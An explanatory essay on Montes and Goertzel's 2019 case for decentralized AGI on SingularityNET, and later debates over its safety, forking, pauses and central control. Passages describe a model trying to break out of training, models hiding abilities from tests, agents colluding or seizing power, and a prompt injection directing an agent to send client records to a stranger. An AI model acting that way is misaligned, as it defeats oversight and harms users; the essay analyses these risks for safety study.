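# Gabriel Axel Montes and Ben Goertzel's case for decentralized AGI

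## Who Montes and Goertzel are and what they proposed in 2019

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. In 2019 the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that AGI should grow out of an open market, where AI programs from many developers sell services to one another and no company owns the marketplace. They made this proposal in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, a five-page paper in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Their case study was SingularityNET, a market for AI services that Goertzel and colleagues had launched in 2017. It runs on a distributed ledger, or blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep so that no one party can alter it alone.

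### The authors

Montes came to AI from the study of the mind. In *Gabriel Axel*, an early profile for the Interacting Minds Centre in Aarhus, he described his doctoral work at the University of Newcastle in Australia on mind-body techniques that might help stroke patients regain a sense of agency. According to *Gabriel Axel Montes, Ph.D.*, a profile by the California Institute for Human Science, he began working on AGI with Goertzel as early as 2017 and has led AI product development at SingularityNET and at another AI company, VERSES AI. He now directs the institute's master's programme in AGI, which it calls the first accredited degree of its kind. His current work centres on "cognitive integrity", his term for the capacity of people and institutions to maintain sound attention, trust and decision-making under pressure. In preprints from 2026, he takes a more even-handed view of central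 control than he and Goertzel did in 2019.

Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and has researched AGI for more than thirty years. He launched the AGI software project OpenCog in 2008, chairs the AGI Society and leads the SingularityNET Foundation. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, a later essay for the newspaper City A.M., he wrote that he spent more time running SingularityNET than on the AGI software because he wanted "a vast network of people" to control thinking machines.

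Goertzel founded SingularityNET, the project he and Montes held up as an example, and Montes was a collaborator. In the abstract of their 2019 article, they call it "a watershed project" and identify Goertzel as one of its developers, but they don't mention Montes's connection. Because of these ties, their case study is much more useful for learning what the designers intended than for judging whether the design worked.

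### Three words that come apart

The article's title combines three adjectives that people often use interchangeably. AI is distributed when it runs on many machines, whoever owns them. It is decentralized when no single party owns or controls it. It is democratized when many people can use, build, earn from and help govern it.

If a company trains a chatbot and runs copies of it in forty data centres around the world, the system is distributed, and a fire in one building will not stop it. It is not decentralized, because the company can retrain the model, raise the price or switch off every copy. Whether it is democratized depends on which part of the definition one applies, since hundreds of millions of people may use the chatbot every week without having a vote on its behaviour or a share of its income.

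Now suppose the company hands the chatbot to a ledger-based network that has no owner, where the people who hold the network's tokens (tradable units on the ledger) vote on decisions. If a dozen investors hold most of the tokens, no single party controls the system, but ordinary users have no more say than before.

Writers on blockchains had drawn the first of these distinctions before 2019. In a 2017 essay, reprinted by FEE as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum ledger, treated the number of computers in a system and the number of people or organizations controlling them as largely independent questions. The founders of SONM, a blockchain computing project, considered who settles conflicts. They wrote in *Multi-agent systems and decentralized artificial superintelligence* (2017) that distributed AI usually keeps a common governing body for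 critical decisions, whereas a fully decentralized system is managed only through local interactions between agents, the separate programs that make it up.

"Democratized" is the loosest of the three words. Several large technology companies had adopted the democratization of AI as a goal, but Garvey, in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, found that their efforts resembled older giveaways of free software, and that it was unclear whether any idea of democratic government informed them. Blockchain projects have a similar problem. Goertzel told VentureBeat that Bitcoin and Ethereum "are oligopolies too", because a few large token holders control those markets, and he said that his team had designed SingularityNET's economic rules to keep a few parties from taking it over. But according to the white paper of NuNet, a partner project, SingularityNET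 aims to become a democratically governed cooperative only "when matured".

### The argument of the article

Montes and Goertzel begin by arguing that an oligopoly of "centralized mega-corporations" dominates AI and that these corporations serve their own stakeholders. Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, cites them on the power of a few corporations and reports that Apple had bought 29 AI companies since 2010, Google 15 and Microsoft 13. He argues that only companies with a great deal of capital can pay for data centres, data and specialists together, and that smaller companies end up renting computing power from the large companies they hope to compete with.

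In his City A.M. essay, Goertzel borrowed an explanation for such concentration from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. In a game where people repeatedly bet against one another, a player with large reserves can accept a risky bet with a good average return, while a player without them has to decline it because a single loss would be ruinous. The richer player therefore earns slightly more on average, has larger reserves in the next round, and over many rounds ends up with nearly everything, even if nobody cheats. If this is right, breaking up today's companies would reduce concentration only temporarily, and Goertzel concluded that the only workable approach was to change the rules of the game.

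The next complaint in the 2019 article is about access. Businesses of every kind now need AI, but many lack the capital to develop their own. Independent developers have programs to offer but lack visibility and a source of revenue. Montes and Goertzel thought this imbalance had a "high potential to lead to inequitable circumstances", with bad consequences for humanity.

They also pointed to a technical obstacle, the lack of interoperability standards, which are agreed formats that let one program use another's output. Without them, a developer connecting a speech recognizer to a translator has to write custom code for that pair and rewrite it whenever either program changes. In the market they proposed, a small business could pay per call for an AI service instead of building one, a lone developer could list a program where buyers search, and common formats would let the programs work together.

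An ordinary online store with a single owner could also do most of that. With the ledger, there is no owner who could later raise the fees, favour its own products or expel a competitor. This addresses the complaint about oligopoly, but has much less to do with visibility, revenue or file formats. The project's supporters seem to have held a similar view. The Sociable reported that the platform's blockchain foundation was not considered crucial yet, but would become critical once more powerful AI emerged.

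Verdegem in effect accepts the diagnosis but rejects the market. He sees turning data into a tradable good as one cause of the problem, and proposes a commons instead, with publicly funded computing power, data trusts that hold people's data for agreed purposes, and collective ownership of the technologies that produce AI. The case against the oligopoly doesn't settle whether tokens or public ownership is better. That depends on whether a token market can avoid the compounding of wealth that Goertzel himself described, since its participants also differ in how much they can afford to lose on a bet.

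### One transaction on SingularityNET

In *AI for Everyone*, an essay for the news site CoinDesk, Goertzel (2019) gave an example of the kind of exchange the market is meant for. A research lab wants to know which of the roughly 25,000 human genes contribute to prostate cancer, but it has DNA from only a few hundred people, too few to draw solid conclusions about so many genes.

The lab first has to find a suitable program. SingularityNET keeps a public registry on the ledger, which customers can search by organization, service name or tag. The registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger, so nobody needs to operate it as a business. In Goertzel's story, the lab picks a service called Disease Analyst, which specializes in the causes of human disease.

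The lab then sets money aside. Every payment on Ethereum, the ledger on which SingularityNET began, carries a fee, which could exceed the price of a service that costs a fraction of a cent per call. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that SingularityNET adopted payment channels to reduce these costs. The customer locks tokens in an escrow contract and reserves them for one provider. With each request, the customer sends a signed promise to pay the running total, and these promises stay off the ledger. To collect the money, the provider submits the latest promise and the contract releases the tokens. A few ledger entries can cover hundreds of calls, and neither side has to trust the other with the deposit.

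Once the payment is in place, the Disease Analyst starts work and finds that it has too little data. It sends a request to a second program, the Analogy Master, which specializes in applying knowledge from one field to another. The Analogy Master might use what scientists know about similar cancers in mice, but it has no mouse data, so it sends a request to a third program, the Data Connector, which finds and prepares the right datasets. The Analogy Master draws inferences from the mouse data and sends them to the Disease Analyst, and the lab receives a list of candidate genes. The lab doesn't need to know that the other two programs took part. Those programs don't need to read the patients' records, because techniques such as homomorphic encryption allow computation on data without decrypting it.

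Goertzel's example leaves out the payments between the programs. In a draft white paper excerpted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, SingularityNET's team describes AI agents that "exchange work and subcontract". Under this arrangement, the lab pays the Disease Analyst, which passes part of its fee to the Analogy Master, which pays the Data Connector. The three programs may belong to three owners who have never met.

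For this to happen without human help, the programs need a shared way of describing what they do. SingularityNET has been developing a language for this, AI-DSL, in which a service would state its inputs and outputs, the time and cost of a task, and its payment details. Goertzel told VentureBeat that he wanted developers with programs on the network, not an expert committee, to decide these formats by vote. AI-DSL would address one of the article's main complaints, but it was still under development five years later, when *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2024.

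The gene search was hypothetical, and Goertzel acknowledged in the same essay that no decentralized AI network yet had wide commercial adoption. He later said in an interview for UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future* that his team had been "too ignorant" in 2017 to build decentralized multi-agent AI properly, and was trying again with a new ledger, ASI Chain.

### From a market to AGI

Montes and Goertzel make their most ambitious claim at the end of the abstract, where they write that decentralizing AI will create the infrastructure for AIs to coordinate their actions, and that this coordination will greatly help AI develop into AGI that is both highly capable and "beneficial for humanity and beyond".

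The gene search shows the reasoning behind the first half of this claim, that coordination leads towards general intelligence. None of the three programs could have answered the lab's question alone. Goertzel expected both the individual programs and the network's coordinated activity to be intelligent, with some capacity to generalize at each level. He told Bitcoin Magazine that basic research on reasoning, learning and memory would still be needed, and that the platform would give this research a setting where it could have a rapid effect.

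Goertzel also conceded that the same cooperation between programs can take place inside a large corporation. This weakens the link between decentralization and AGI. If general intelligence can come from many specialized programs working together, a company that owns a thousand of them can also try to build it, and can impose common formats without a vote. An open market might still attract a greater variety of programs than any company would write. That is a reason to expect some advantage, but it doesn't show that AGI needs a market without an owner.

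Montes and Goertzel also claim that AGI from such a market would be beneficial, but their abstract gives no mechanism. Goertzel separately gave some of the reasoning to VentureBeat, saying he saw only two possible futures, one in which giant corporations control superhuman AI in league with government agencies and one in which a broad sample of the world's people develop it together. He dismissed the idea of entrusting the job to a hundred "noble, good-hearted geniuses", saying that history offers little encouragement for such schemes. This argument is about who can be trusted with power, and it assumes that those who build an AGI, or the public that guides it, will be able to steer it. In the City A.M. essay, Goertzel called decentralization "not intrinsically a good thing" and said it can work better or worse than centralization depending on the circumstances. His formal argument that decentralization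 makes AGI safer dates from 2026.

In their joint abstract, Montes and Goertzel base their case mainly on fairness and access. The harm they describe there is inequity, and they do not mention loss of control over AI or human extinction.

The article's keywords include "consciousness" alongside "blockchain" and "governance", and the two men's later work helps explain why. A year later, in the book chapter *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2020) discussed the "mindplex", a collective mind that is conscious as a whole and whose members, human or artificial, are each conscious too. They proposed running AI on distributed ledgers to support the growth of a global brain of this type. In their book for general readers, *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel and Montes (2024) added that people must rapidly develop their compassion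 and ethics along with their technology if they are to prosper alongside superintelligent machines. The market they proposed in 2019 was thus part of a larger hope that humans and AIs would grow into a shared mind. In the 2020 chapter, they also wrote that engineers should build mindplexes in tandem with "ethical and value-alignment considerations". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value.

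## The theoretical case that decentralization makes AGI safer

In his other writings, Goertzel gave the reasons, missing from the 2019 abstract, why AGI from an open market might benefit humanity. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls AGI will steer it towards their own ends, which means profit for a company and national power for a state.
2. A network without an owner has no single controller who could misuse it in this way.
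3. Wide participation brings in more people's values and more people's scrutiny.
4. Therefore, AGI that grows on such a network is more likely to benefit people than AGI that a company or a state controls.

In 2019, Montes and Goertzel jointly put forward only the conclusion and the part of the first premise about companies. They proposed the ownerless market mainly to make access more equal. The concern about national power, the idea that decentralization prevents misuse, and the premise about values and scrutiny come from Goertzel's work without Montes. An early version appears in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), and the fullest appears in Goertzel's June 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*.

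People outside the decentralized AI movement share the worry about control. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *All Watched Over* on the blog Windows on Theory. He reasons that AI systems become more intelligent with more computing power, data and electricity, so the few parties that can afford the largest systems may capture all the economic value. He also thinks people may find it hard to resist giving AI more control in return for military or economic advantage. He worries that concentration of power, whether in a few organizations or in the AI itself, could be the "default path".

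He still thinks people, institutions and legislators can choose a different path, and he puts his hope in checks and balances without proposing a token network. His warning supports the first premise, but he leaves open whether an ownerless network is the right remedy.

### From open code to an ownerless network

Goertzel was thinking about decentralized control of AI in the 1990s, before blockchains existed. In a 2012 paper, he and Joel Pitt, his OpenCog collaborator, asked how to make "Friendly" AI more likely, meaning advanced AI that acts for human benefit. They doubted that anyone could guarantee it. They compared open development, modeled on the Linux operating system, with secret development by a select group. They preferred the open approach, though they called this an intuition.

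They distrusted self-appointed elites, even highly moral ones. They also cited "Linus's law", the programmers' saying that if enough people read the code, every bug will be easy for someone to find. In their view, secrecy is unreliable protection because outsiders can seize a closed project by force, its leaders can go astray, and a member can defect.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered the opposing risk that terrorists would fork an open project, copying and adapting it for their own ends. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because people who join such groups rarely have the skill to turn published science into working systems. They admitted that they couldn't measure how much protection this lack of skill gives. That protection also seems likely to weaken as AI improves, since a capable AI could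 supply the missing skill.

By 2023, Goertzel's focus had moved from who can read the code to who runs the live system. In the overview *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), written with Bogdanov and colleagues, he said that good outcomes look less likely if a small group controls the first powerful AGIs, citing the maxim that power corrupts. He again offered Linux as a model, along with the internet. Anyone can make a complete copy of Linux that works as well as the original, which its users consider a virtue, but Goertzel would later want an AGI network that could not be copied this way.

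### The seven conditions

Goertzel wrote the 2026 essay in reply to proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI for handling AI that improves itself. He set a modest target he calls "acatastrophe", meaning that an AGI never destroys or egregiously harms humanity, whether or not it shares human values. He argued that whether openness or central control is safer depends on seven conditions, or "hinges". For each, he made a claim about Hyperon, his AGI framework, running on the ledger ASI Chain.

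That combination was still a plan. In November 2025, the ASI Alliance, a group of decentralized AI projects that Goertzel heads, released an early version of Hyperon and a developers' version of ASI Chain. The roadmap in the alliance's *ASI:Chain* lists basic parts such as a node and a wallet as complete, but work on the first section of the ledger for Hyperon as "Not Started". Forkast reported after Goertzel's essay came out that the ledger was still at the developers' stage.

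Whether AGI needs giant computers determines whether anyone can restrict it. If AGI runs only on machines that a handful of companies and governments can afford, inspectors can find those machines and limit their use. Goertzel claims that Hyperon will run on ordinary, scattered hardware. The standard way to train a neural network, backpropagation, passes error signals back through the whole network. He prefers methods such as predictive coding, where each part learns mainly from nearby parts, because they make it easier to divide the work among many computers. Whether this approach can produce AGI is unknown, and Goertzel himself writes "if we do manage to pull off" such a system. Barak describes a trend away from scattered hardware, towards bigger systems in ever larger data centres.

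Goertzel's case is strongest on observability, which is whether people can tell what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it has rewritten its own code. Hyperon keeps much of its knowledge in a graph that people can query, and its logic engine produces chains of inference that they can read. Programmers can already examine these features of the software's design. But Goertzel and colleagues also allow for entirely neural components, and even if inferences are readable, an auditor with a billion of them would still have to find the one that matters. Nobody has shown that people could follow the system at the level of AGI.

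Goertzel does not predict the speed of takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves once it starts improving itself. Gradual progress would give the leader a commercial advantage, while sudden progress might let the leader control the future. He expects Hyperon to improve in small steps that people can inspect, for instance by proposing a new program and testing it. This is a design aim, and small steps can still come faster than anyone can read them. In 2012 he and Pitt wanted early self-improvement to be slow and to involve many people. But nobody can order a network without an owner to slow down unless its participants have agreed on a procedure beforehand.

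Two of the conditions concern how easily a group can run a copy alone and whether the larger network stays more capable than that copy. Goertzel claims that a copy will lose much of its ability when it is separated from the network, and that the network will improve faster as more people join, but he has not demonstrated either effect.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on how quickly an attack does harm, whether defenders can see it coming, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Goertzel compares the network to an immune system. Thousands of independent participants would look for faults, a ledger would record where each program came from, and participants would quickly share repairs. This is plausible for software, where a patch can close a hole, but it too is still an aim. He doesn't claim that it would work for engineered diseases, because no one can recall a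 pathogen after its release.

Stewardship covers both the motives and the competence of those in charge. Goertzel argues that a company will always put its shareholders first and a state will always prioritize its own dominance, while a network's goals would be some blend of its participants' goals. He wants voting that takes reputation into account and constitutional limits on what the majority can do. In an interview with DL News, he also described checks on code before it runs, time locks, and delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the ledger's operators. Delegated proof of stake usually gives more votes to people with more tokens, the kind of influence he hopes to restrain. According to the roadmap, neither democratic governance nor the tuning of the reputation system had begun.

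### What happens when a group runs its own copy

Suppose a dozen people download Hyperon's public code and as much of the network's knowledge as they can reach, then run it on rented servers with new goals. The software will work. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon "can operate perfectly well without" the decentralized tools, on conventional server farms. If Goertzel is right that AGI won't need a giant computer, the low hardware requirement that frees it from large companies also makes it cheaper to misuse. Once the copy leaves the network, other participants can no longer see what it does.

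Goertzel still expects the copy to fall behind. It has a snapshot of the network's shared picture of the world but gets no further updates. It also loses the other developers' programs and the reputation records that help determine which of them to trust. In his earlier gene search example, the Disease Analyst would lose the Analogy Master and the Data Connector. Meanwhile, the network keeps gaining participants and knowledge. Goertzel calls this a "soft moat" because nothing prevents the copying, but the copy is worth much less.

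The copy could still be dangerous even if it falls behind. If the network doubles its ability every six months and the copy doubles every year, then after two years the network will be sixteen times as capable as when they split, and the copy four times. The network is ahead, as Goertzel predicts, but the people with the copy have a system four times as capable as the one they took. A sudden takeoff could be worse, because a copy that made a breakthrough might overtake the network. Goertzel and Pitt warned in 2012 that a society of AGIs offers no sure protection against one member that races ahead while its ethics change.

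Goertzel himself raises the hardest case, in which an AGI one-tenth as intelligent as the network might be enough for a group to make a biological weapon and hide in a bunker for a month while it kills most of humanity. The attackers need only a temporary advantage in one field, while the defenders have to detect and contain threats in all of them. The network might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver it.

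He answers that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because spies and reverse engineers would eventually spread a company's secrets. He allows for exceptions if AGI needs giant facilities and nobody can shrink it, or if the world is under global surveillance. This is a good argument that secrecy wouldn't be permanent, but even temporary secrecy can be useful. Two years of it would give defenders time to stockpile vaccines and improve detection, and a leak to one rival state would put the system in fewer hands than a public download.

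Goertzel also concedes that a determined state could rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, and that large token holders, or "whales", could take control of its governance. He calls the whale problem unsolved.

About a week later, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposed a way to make copies weaker. It focused on inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses the next step from the many possible ones. Hyperon would learn this skill by recording which steps had worked in biology, finance and other fields, then combining the lessons. A thief would want this combined skill most, so Goertzel would avoid storing it in any one place.

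Secret sharing can split a key among five people so that any three can use it together, while any two learn nothing about it. Multiparty computation, a related technique, lets people calculate a result from their pieces without showing them to one another. Under Goertzel's scheme, which he calls "cryptographic laterality", computers across the network would hold pieces of the inference controller and jointly work out the next step, revealing only that step. Most reasoning would happen without encryption, because encryption takes a lot of computation.

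Goertzel also gives a precise version of the goal. Let Cap(W) be the ability of the whole network W, and Fork(W) the most ability that an adversary with a given budget and amount of time could extract from it. If θ is the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe, the network needs

Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W).

This is a stricter test than staying ahead, and it rules out the biological weapon case, where the copy is far weaker than the network but still above θ. Goertzel argues that the network could gain this extra safety with little loss of ability. If several reasoning strategies come within a small margin ε of the best one, the network can pick whichever is hardest to copy and lose at most ε. He has not yet shown that any strategy within that margin is hard enough to copy.

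The proposal was a first draft, and Goertzel described his work on the mathematics as "just getting started". He acknowledged that an adversary could train an imitation on the network's answers, that authorized users could still ask for something harmful, and that someone might use fake identities to gather enough votes. The protection would also be weak early on, before the network had built up much shared experience. The system would also be less observable than the reasoning Goertzel praised in Part 1, which anyone can inspect. Nobody could read the complete controller, and auditors would have to rely on records and selective disclosures.

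### From wide participation to good values

Even if all of this worked, and no large token holder captured the votes, the participants might use their power badly. For example, a safety review might delay every new program on the network by a week. Developers would earn more without it, and the victims of a disaster would mostly be people who hold no tokens, so a large and honest majority could vote to abolish it. A blend of the participants' goals represents only those who participate. In the same essay, Goertzel worries about how people in the Central African Republic will fare during the transition to AGI, but they are unlikely to hold many tokens.

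Some of Goertzel's own observations add to the doubt. In the 2026 essay, he notes that most people who have caused massive destruction were not psychopaths and shared broad human values. In the 2023 overview, he describes experiments in which language models were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. He concludes that people usually know what is right but put themselves or their tribe first. If so, an AGI may learn little about ethics from having more participants. The participants could still restrain one another's selfishness, but how well would depend on the voting rules and on who profits.

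The case for participation is better when it is treated as a way to correct mistakes. In his City A.M. essay, Goertzel called participatory control "by far our best bet" for AGI that develops cooperatively with humanity as values change. People who can see a system and vote on it have a chance to notice harm and object, which they may not have if a company keeps the system secret. But they need the skill and time to examine it. Goertzel accepts this in his condition on stewardship, which says that a well-meaning steward who can't keep up fails as badly as a selfish one.

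In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wanted to collect human values over the internet to guide an AGI's goals, but they saw that gathering many people online wouldn't be enough, because people there seek out those who agree with them and exchange messages too short for serious argument. They hoped for a "conceptual blend", a new position that keeps enough of each side's essential concerns for everyone to accept it. Their example was a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which people with opposing views worked through possible futures together in great detail. A token vote counts the opinions people already have, without this joint work, and gives the rich more votes where votes follow stake.

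## Objections from technical alignment and central control, and Montes's later view

Goertzel's argument is mainly about who controls AGI, but many AI safety researchers worry that nobody will control it. If engineers can't make a powerful system safe, spreading its ownership among many people doesn't help.

### If nobody can make AGI safe

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, pressed Goertzel on this in a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Both expect AGI around 2029 and far more capable systems soon afterwards. Both also think such systems could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether that is likely.

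Shapira expected AIs to rapidly become better at achieving their goals, even when others wanted something else. Two computers can both get faster without harming each other, but two systems that pursue goals in the same world can get in each other's way. He therefore found it hard to imagine many parties, each with a superhuman AI, settling into a balance.

Suppose each AGI has a 1% chance of trying to seize power. With a hundred AGIs whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each attempt is less likely to succeed, however, because the other AGIs may be able to stop it. That depends on whether defenders have the advantage, which is one of Goertzel's seven conditions, and on whether the AGIs have different faults. If developers trained all hundred in the same flawed way, there may be no safe majority to stop an attempt.

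Goertzel replied that superintelligent AIs in a network would probably form a mindplex, the collective mind that he and Montes had described in 2020. Its members could exchange knowledge directly, and he thinks agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them. But he accepted that a mindplex might not help much if its members were all selfish, and that one could itself be malevolent. This concession is important because decentralization can't replace alignment if the network is safe only when most of its members are already safe.

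Goertzel thinks aligning the members is achievable, and compares it to bringing up children. Engineers would make compassion one of the system's main goals, then work with the system on beneficial projects as it matures. Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from the start. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn, and said that engineers would have to design an AGI's motivations to provide something similar. He also dismissed the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He said that such combinations may be possible, but that what matters is how probable they are in the systems people actually build. This is reasonable, but he and Shapira disagree about that probability, and neither has a good way to measure it.

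An AGI that can rewrite its own code might lose the goals it started with. Goertzel has a mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence would probably keep its goals, since it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has no such proof for an AGI of roughly human ability, which can't model itself and the world as well. But he considers the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

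Goertzel's team has already seen small failures of this kind in OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can modify its own program. It sometimes disabled itself or badly misunderstood what a user wanted. The team now has it test changes on a clone first. This should catch a change that breaks the program, but a subtle shift in goals might not show up in a short trial. Shapira asked Goertzel when he would start trading capability for better alignment, and Goertzel said "we haven't hit that point yet".

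Goertzel also argues that avoiding catastrophe doesn't require full agreement on values. In his June 2026 essay he asked only that AGI never destroy or egregiously harm humanity. He gave some of the reasoning in 2025 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, where he said that people disagree with one another and are inconsistent themselves. For example, he would feed a hungry child in front of him rather than buy a music keyboard, but at home he buys the keyboard. An AGI can't match values that nobody holds consistently, so he would settle for "approximately correct" values that change slowly and in close contact with human values.

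The lower target avoids many moral disputes but is harder to specify than it looks. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, suggested requiring only that AI not cause human extinction or take complete control. Goertzel answered that even this was ambiguous, because some people would regard brain implants as the end of humanity. He recalled Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots ordered to guard people from harm take away people's tools and drug the unhappy. An AGI would need to understand human values fairly well to avoid even egregious harm, and it would also have to care about them. Shapira's objection still applies to the requirement that it care, no matter how many people own the system.

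### A project that someone can stop

If alignment might fail, people need to be able to stop an AGI project, which is easier when they know who is running it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make AGI development less dangerous if the US government brought all of it under its direct control, but she doesn't argue that the government should do so.

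She sees the main advantage of a single project as having one set of rules for when to pause, which it could do because it would have no domestic competitor. Companies in a race have reasons to weaken their rules, and she notes that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

Suppose a junior technician sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. Under her scheme, the technician tells a designated colleague, who stops the training run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model can't talk them out of it. Within about an hour, the technician justifies the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, it goes to a senior official and a board of technical experts. To restart, the developers must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based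 argument that continuing is safe enough. The board would also review safety cases before training starts, before staff use the model and before the model gets access to more systems.

The government could also help protect the model from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

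A network without an owner would struggle to match this, because anyone running a separate copy could ignore a stop order.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo". She says models may behave well in tests while hiding dangerous abilities, and leaders who fear a foreign rival may accept too much risk. She also thinks developers can't yet write full safety cases for much more advanced models, so the project would probably have to pause. She would limit the board to questions of technical safety, but her study doesn't otherwise address the concentration of power.

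That omission matters because concentrated power is Goertzel's chief objection. He told Shapira that, realistically, in the years after the first AGI, either many groups will have their own systems or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will each control one. He called a benevolent, democratic world government a pleasant idea but saw no sign of one coming. Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards might prevent an accident inside an American project, but they would do much less to restrain a president who wanted to misuse a system that worked properly.

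### The proposals to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a middle course in which separate developers keep control of their own systems but coordinate on the most dangerous step. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In one safety experiment, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97%, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Anthropic warned that people may become unable to review code as fast as AI writes it, and that full self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control.

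Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, points out that the company only wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic also proposed global mechanisms to verify any slowdown, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). OpenAI had raised similar concerns in December 2025, when it described self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

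In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

Goertzel doubts that such a pause would work. In his June essay, he argued that inspectors can verify a pause only if AGI needs huge data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes looking for secret training runs through their electricity use and for undeclared data centres through remote sensing, but neither method would find an AGI spread across the phones and laptops that Goertzel hopes to use. She also suggests building controls into AI chips, but these would not cover ordinary processors.

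If Goertzel is right about the hardware, a pause on AGI would be very hard to enforce. That wouldn't make it safe to continue, since a dangerous copy would also be harder to stop. If Barak is right that AI is moving towards ever larger data centres, inspectors could still verify a pause on the leading companies' systems. Such a pause would give people more time, until someone found a way to do without the data centres.

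Goertzel also argues that a leading company's safeguards serve that company. For example, if one company is six months ahead and every company halves its speed, its closest rival needs a year to reach the point where the leader is today. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that much of what the companies said was reasonable, but thought their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. Others distrust Anthropic for a different reason. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of speeding towards the technology it had warned about.

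A self-interested company can still propose a useful safeguard, and Goertzel's suspicion applies to his own side too. In the same essay, he wrote that any person, company or nation can become grandiose and self-protective under pressure, and admitted that this had happened to him. Developers on a token network also compete for money and computing power. Goertzel said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that members of a decentralized network wouldn't vote to go slowly if they thought a centralized rival was going fast. When Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said he would turn it up, because he expected to reach AGI first anyway.

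Goertzel does want the step from AGI to superintelligence to be gradual. He said on the podcast that he hopes an open, decentralized AGI will come first and design a safety plan for the world, and technology to check that everyone follows it. Governments would then have to choose to adopt the plan. This is close to the verified slowdown that Anthropic wants, except that it would come later and an AGI would do much of the work. This approach would fail if the first AGI belonged to someone else or had the wrong values.

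### Dangers from the network itself

Researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the large laboratories Goertzel wants to compete with, have studied how AGI from a market might go wrong. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Montes and Goertzel's 2019 article among the precedents for what they call "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that comes from many AI agents working together, none of which is an AGI alone.

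In their example, one agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. This is much like the gene search Goertzel imagined for SingularityNET. Tomašev and colleagues think that cost will encourage such arrangements, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. Montes and Goertzel wanted to build AGI this way, but the DeepMind researchers worry that it could appear without anyone intending or noticing it. Developers test agents individually, so they might not notice if a better program for dividing up work suddenly made a whole network far more capable.

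Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe as a group. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching one another, without exchanging messages, and agents might collude on something more harmful in the same way. Coordination can also fail, such as when thousands of agents react to the same signal at once and cause a crash. And if agents with different owners produce a harmful result together, it may be unclear who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

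They propose four layers of defence. Suppose the agent that searches for news opens a web page with hidden instructions to send a client's records to a stranger.

- **Market design** limits what the agent can do. Its registered role lets it search but not send files, and it has put down a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves.
- **Baseline agent safety** sets the conditions for entry. The agent must first have passed tests of its resistance to such tricks, and overseers must be able to switch it off.
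- **Monitoring and oversight** looks for what the tests missed. Software flags the unusual traffic, and human investigators use the logs to trace it back to the web page.
- **Regulation** works from outside the market. The law determines who pays for the damage, and insurers charge more for risky agents.

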